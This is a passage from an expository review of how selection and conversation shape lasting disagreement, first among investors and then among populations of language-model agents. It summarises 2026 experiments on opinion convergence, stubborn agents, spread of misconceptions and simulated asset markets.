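Selection may also act on how people interpret information. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (Innocenti and Rozzi, 2026) simulates 500 agents who receive private signals about whether a firm is doing well, which are right 75% of the time. "Standard" agents know this, but the others treat each signal as either 60% or 90% reliable. The paper calls this choice a narrative.

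Overconfident agents trust signals that support their current view and discount the rest, and underconfident agents do the opposite. Conformists choose whichever narrative brings them closer to the population's average belief, and anti-conformists choose the other one. Every ten periods, agents whose beliefs are far from the firm's true chance of doing well are more likely to leave. The simulations led to these average shares of the population:

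| Type | Firm does well 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformist | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| Underconfident | 25% | 22% | 11% |
| Standard | 15% | 16% | 22% |
| Overconfident | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| Anti-conformist | 10% | 11% | 8% |

Standard agents do badly because they treat the firm's performance as fixed, although it changes from period to period. If the firm does well 70% of the time, they become almost certain that it is doing well, an error of about 30 points. An underconfident agent who stays near 50% is off by only about 20 points. Conformists benefit from following the average belief, which selection keeps close to the truth.

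A new agent of a random type replaces each one that leaves, so no type can disappear for good, however badly it does. The survival of all five types is therefore weaker evidence of coexistence than it seems. The results show more about which types last longer than about whether any would survive without new arrivals. The agents also don't trade, so their errors affect their chances of leaving but not their wealth.

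### How long investors disagree

Surveys suggest that real investors' disagreements last. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), Stefano Giglio and three co-authors repeatedly surveyed wealthy investors and compared their answers with their portfolios. Some investors stayed optimistic and others pessimistic, and demographics explained little of the difference. Innocenti and Rozzi also cite work by Greenwood and Shleifer, who found that investors' expectations of stock returns followed recent returns rather than the returns that standard models predict.

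These surveys don't refute the market selection theorems, because selection can be very slow. Suppose an investor's estimate of the average yearly return on stocks is wrong by four percentage points, and yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20%. If she and an accurate rival both invest to maximize expected logarithmic utility, her wealth relative to the rival's will typically take about 35 years to halve.

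In practice it could take much longer. Giglio and co-authors found that investors with different beliefs held different portfolios, but that the differences were small on average. An error of four percentage points would lead an investor with logarithmic utility to change the share of her wealth in stocks by 100 percentage points. If she changed it by only 20 points, her relative wealth would take nearly 900 years to halve.

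## Do populations of AI agents keep different beliefs?

Giglio and co-authors had to survey investors repeatedly to learn what they believed. Beliefs are easier to track in AI agents. A researcher can run dozens of copies of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, give each copy a role or an opinion, let them exchange messages, and log every reply. An agent's opinion here means the position it states or the probability it gives to a claim.

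Many teams published experiments with populations of AI agents in 2026. In most of them, the agents discuss a question and never find out who was right. The results therefore show how opinions change in conversation, whereas the theory of coexistence is mostly about agents who learn from outcomes.

### Averaging and stubbornness

Researchers usually compare these agents with two older models of opinion. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed one in 1974, in which each agent keeps replacing its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

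xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

Here xᵢ is agent i's opinion, and wᵢⱼ is the weight it puts on agent j's. Weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Under DeGroot's rule, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and others' opinions. Suppose one agent rates a policy at 80 out of 100 and another rates it at 20. The first gives its own opinion a weight of 0.9, the second gives its own 0.7, and each gives the remaining weight to the other's opinion. After one round their ratings are 74 and 38, and they eventually agree on 65, which is closer to the first agent's starting point because that agent gives less weight to the other's opinion. The rule always produces consensus if influence can pass between any two agents, directly or through others, and at least one agent gives its own opinion some weight.

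Each round multiplies the gap between the two agents by 0.6, which is the second-largest eigenvalue, λ, of the matrix of weights. In larger networks, λ also determines how fast disagreement shrinks in the long run. Disagreement then halves about every ln 2/(−ln λ) rounds.

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a permanent pull towards each agent's first opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = γ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − γ) xᵢ(0).

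The number γ measures how open agents are to influence. If γ is one half, the same two agents end up at about 76 and 33 and stay there.

### Where conversation leads

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran discussions among 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work. Each agent started out for, against or neutral on the topic, and exchanged messages with its neighbours for 80 rounds. A separate language model scored how favourable each message was to the topic, from 0 to 1. In the Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of these scores fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1.

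DeGroot's rule correctly predicted that these agents would converge, but not which opinion they would converge on. Its forecasts of their final opinions had a typical error of 0.32, and it picked the right category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while discussions of veganism drifted towards favouring it.

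Small errors in communication can shift the beliefs of a whole group. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) stored the beliefs of 20 agents as numbers outside the language model. The model only turned each number into a statement about an invented policy, and turned other agents' statements back into numbers. When every agent was easy to persuade, the group always reached agreement. The average belief started at 0.50 and ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The last two models distorted opinions mostly in one direction, and the distortion built up as agents repeated what they had heard.

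Groups can come to believe false claims too. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested eight open models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. With the smallest model, one exchange between two agents raised their average belief in a claim by about 0.25 if it was false and 0.23 if it was true, so the agents were agreeing regardless of the facts. Groups of 12 agents then discussed common misconceptions for eight rounds. By the end, agents using Qwen2.5 7B gave the misconceptions an average probability of 0.73 and those using Gemma 3 4B gave them 0.79, but those using Llama 3.1 8B gave them only 0.14.

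Dhayalkar attributes such results to small biases in each exchange that add up. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 7B's average bias on false claims was slightly negative. The bias may depend on what the agents already believe.

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, ran similar tests on leading models from mid-2026. Yang gave agents starting opinions between 0 and 100 on questions including whether the Earth is flat. Groups of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 agents ended up rejecting the flat-Earth claim whatever their starting opinions, while groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash agents stayed at the average of the opinions they were assigned. When a group rejects a falsehood, its members may not have learned anything from one another, since each copy of the model may already have known the answer.

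On debatable topics such as remote work, the four models that Yang tested this way all ended close to their starting average, as DeGroot's rule predicts when influence is balanced. Yazici and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their agents wrote arguments while Yang's revised numbers, and a model's own leanings can show more in arguments.

Conversation can also improve a group's answers. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied about 10,000 communities, mostly of 32 agents, over eight rounds. On mathematics questions with two possible answers, majorities switched from incorrect to correct more often than the reverse in all four models tested. Agents with the correct answer seemed to have more influence. On political statements, majorities moved from left to right more often than from right to left. Repeated runs of the same community often ended differently,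 so a single discussion is weak evidence of what a population will come to believe.

AI agents' opinions can converge even when the agents don't talk to each other. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran discussions of abortion, climate policy, immigration and elections among 25 agents with roles such as nurse or shop owner. They paired each discussion with a run in which the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. The variance in the isolated agents' opinions still fell by 44%, almost all of it between the first two rounds. The prompts may explain part of that drop, because only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned position.

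Conversation removed much more of the variance, but not through compromise. The two sides started out equal in size, yet in 53 of 108 discussions every agent that still held a position ended on the same side. In 21 of these, all 25 agents reached the same extreme, whereas averaging their views would have left them near the middle.

### Does it matter who talks to whom?

Yazici and colleagues found that the network predicted how quickly agents converged but was a poor guide to their final opinion. The time it took for disagreement to halve closely followed the formula based on λ, which gives 1.4 rounds at λ = 0.6 and 6.6 rounds at λ = 0.9. Dhayalkar's paper, whose title says that the network doesn't matter, looked at where groups end up rather than how quickly they converge. Changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up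 to 0.82.

If an experiment stops early, slow convergence can therefore look like lasting disagreement. In one of Yang's tests, six agents exchanged written arguments for only four rounds. When everyone read everyone else, the final spread of opinions among Claude or GPT agents was no more than about 5 points out of 100. When the agents sat in a ring and read only their two neighbours, the spread was about 35 points, which Yang attributes to slower mixing.

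The discussions run by Fadel and colleagues lasted ten rounds, and the network made some difference there too:

| What each agent read | Average number of neighbours | Average loss of variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only its own replies | 0 | 44% |
| Mostly nearby agents on a ring, with a few shortcuts | 6 | 70% |
| Mostly agents in its own half of the population | 6.4 to 7.1 | 82% |
| Everyone | 24 | 86% |

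The number of neighbours can't fully explain the pattern, since the two middle kinds of network had nearly the same number but different results. However, Fadel and colleagues drew only three networks of each kind, and the difference in results was not statistically significant.

The network may matter more when a new claim has to spread from a few agents to the rest. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that beliefs spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. It also finds that removing an established belief is harder than preventing it. Two identical populations could therefore hold different beliefs only because different claims reached them first.

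### Prompts that keep agents apart

The easiest way to preserve disagreement among AI agents is to prompt them for it. Yang set up two communities with opposite opinions. With ordinary instructions, the gap between them shrank to 38% to 55% of its original size in all five models. When the prompt gave agents a confirmation bias, the gap was 102% to 109% of its original size.

Such an instruction doesn't always prevent convergence. Fadel and colleagues told 13 of their 25 agents that, like people, they were more likely to believe information that supported their views. These 13 agents started on both sides, so some of them must have changed sides or become neutral in the 53 discussions that ended one-sided. Fadel's models were much smaller than Yang's, and the other 12 agents had no such instruction. Fadel and colleagues never ran the discussions without the instruction, so it may still have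 slowed convergence.

The paper also tests three prompting strategies for protecting diversity. In the most successful one, agents saw anonymous arguments grouped by side and considered them in two different orders. An agent's opinion changed only if both orders moved it in the same direction. This doubled the final variance from 0.113 to 0.226, which was still less than half the starting value of 0.573. The strategies mostly delayed the loss of half the variance by about one round.

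Akbar and colleagues built stubbornness into the program instead. Each agent treats its initial belief b₀ as if it rested on κ observations. Every statement it hears counts as one more observation, and every new statement reduces the weight of the earlier ones by 30%. If the statements it hears always support a belief of e, its own belief settles at

(κb₀ + e/0.3) / (κ + 1/0.3).

An agent that starts at 0.9 and keeps hearing statements that support 0.5 settles at 0.83 with κ = 16 and at 0.59 with κ = 1. In groups that mixed stubborn and flexible agents, final beliefs closely matched the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with R² between 0.93 and 0.99 for the four language models tested.

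This disagreement depended on agents forgetting earlier statements. If they kept giving every statement its full weight, as Bayes' rule requires in this set-up, the stubborn agent's opinion would be at 0.53 after 200 statements. When Akbar and colleagues ran a version without forgetting, opinions nearly converged, much as the shared record eventually outweighs initial beliefs in fictitious play. The Friedkin–Johnsen model therefore describes agents who keep returning to their first opinion, not agents who steadily accumulate evidence. Ordinary language models may not keep returning to their first opinion. In Yang's written discussions, Claude and GPT agents built on their latest opinion and gave almost no weight to their first.

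A few stubborn agents can prevent consensus even if they persuade no one. Dhayalkar simulated populations of 10,000 agents using rules fitted to the real models' exchanges, and held up to 10% of the agents at a belief of 0.95. This moved the average belief by at most 0.15, but the share of Llama populations that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero. Part of that fall follows from defining consensus as a standard deviation below 0.12. If the calculation includes the stubborn agents and they make up 10% of the population, there is consensus only when the other agents settle on a value above about 0.55.

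### Different models, roles and data

Agents with the same instructions can behave differently because they run on different language models. In Yang's written discussions, Claude and GPT agents converged when everyone could read everyone else, but DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents stayed between 59 and 76 points apart. DeepSeek agents hardly moved in response to the group's written arguments, even though they had been the easiest to influence in a simpler test, where they moved 43% of the way towards a single neighbour's number. How easily an agent is influenced in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond in another.

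In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model from that of the role. In 2,560 runs, 48 agents judged medical claims, such as whether a drug treats asthma, and then saw a summary of their neighbours' answers in each of ten rounds. Some populations used only a general-purpose Llama 3 model. Others also included versions trained further on subjects such as medicine, chemistry or mathematics.

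Giving copies of the general model different roles, such as "mathematician", made them change their answers more often, but they tended to change back. In 65% of these runs, every agent gave the same answer from the start. When populations included specialist models, only 70% of agents on average gave the most common answer at first. Conversation raised this share by 17 to 19 percentage points, but it stayed lower than in populations without specialists. Matching a specialist's role to its training had no detectable effect on the final level of agreement.

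A population of differently trained models is therefore more likely to contain lasting differences than one model given many personas, although ten rounds are too few to show how long those differences last. El and colleagues also ran mixed communities of 32 GPT-5.6 agents and 32 DeepSeek-V4 agents. Their formula predicted the agents' opinions fairly well, but they didn't test whether mixing the models kept opinions further apart.

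Researchers know least about differences that come from the data agents have seen. Savcisens and colleagues used specialists that had learned from different texts, but the specialists' developers had also used different training methods. In El and colleagues' mathematics discussions, each agent had seen the solution to a different problem, but the experiment had no comparison group in which every agent had seen the same solution. Neither experiment isolates the case that matters most in the theory of self-confirming equilibrium, where identical agents disagree only because their experiences differ.

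### Learning from results

A few experiments do give agents repeated feedback. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) ran groups of ten agents for 100 rounds, in which the agents chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Agents could learn from their own payoffs, and in some groups they could also look at another agent's last choice and payoff.

Seeing others' results made the agents more alike. Among agents running GPT-OSS-20B, 93% of copied options were better than anything the copying agent had found itself, so copying made sense for each of them. But the group tried far fewer options and earned 21% less in total than agents who worked alone. Long deliberation also used up some agents' budgets before they could choose. In a second experiment, agents wrote, revised and copied instructions for solving tasks. By the end, most agents' instructions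 descended from only one or two of the group's first revisions.

Agents that learn alone can instead settle on different choices. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes runs in which an agent chose 50 times between two other agents to do a task. In most of the 30 runs, the agent settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even if it was the worse one. Identical agents facing the same odds thus ended up with opposite habits, like the optimists and pessimists who stopped trying an option or never started.

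*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) finds that when agents with prior knowledge began to receive data, the first step overwrote most of what they had believed. So these habits don't prove that language models keep their initial beliefs. Overreaction to early evidence could explain both the habits and this finding. An agent that overreacts will lose its initial belief if it keeps receiving data, but if it stops trying an option after a bad start, it will keep its first impression of that option.

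The closest experiment to the theory is a simulated market. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The agents saw past prices and their own earnings, but not the formula that set the price:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

The asset is worth 60, and if all the agents always forecast 60, that is the price. If they all always forecast 70, the price is about 69.5, but their earnings are still within 1% of the maximum. Disagreement costs them much more than this shared mistake. If three agents forecast 60 and three forecast 70, the price is about 64.8, and the two groups earn about 54% and 44% of the maximum.

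Saxena and colleagues tested 15 language models. When all six agents ran on the same model, the price settled at 60 with some models and formed large bubbles with others. When the agents ran on different models, the same mixture could produce a stable price in one run and repeated bubbles in another. The most advanced models forecast prices near 60 when every agent ran on the same model, but began to follow trends when the other agents did. Like Brock and Hommes's farmers, they changed how they forecast in response to the market, so differences between models didn't lead to fixed differences in behaviour.

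An earlier study, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), found that prices usually stayed near the asset's true value even in mixed markets. Saxena and colleagues suggest that markets in such experiments looked stable because the agents were too similar. The traders in the 2025 study also finished with more similar amounts of money than human traders do, which leaves less room for wealth to shift towards traders with better beliefs. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), simulated traders traded more when their price forecasts were further apart, but this doesn't establish whether the same traders stayed optimistic or pessimistic.

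No published experiment seems to have given groups of AI agents explicitly different models of the world and then let them learn repeatedly from the same outcomes. A simple first experiment could use the fair coin watched by groups A and B. Researchers could give half the agents A's model and the other half B's, and reward all of them for accurate forecasts. In theory the two halves would disagree forever. Language models might not, because after a few hundred tosses they could ignore what the researchers had told them.
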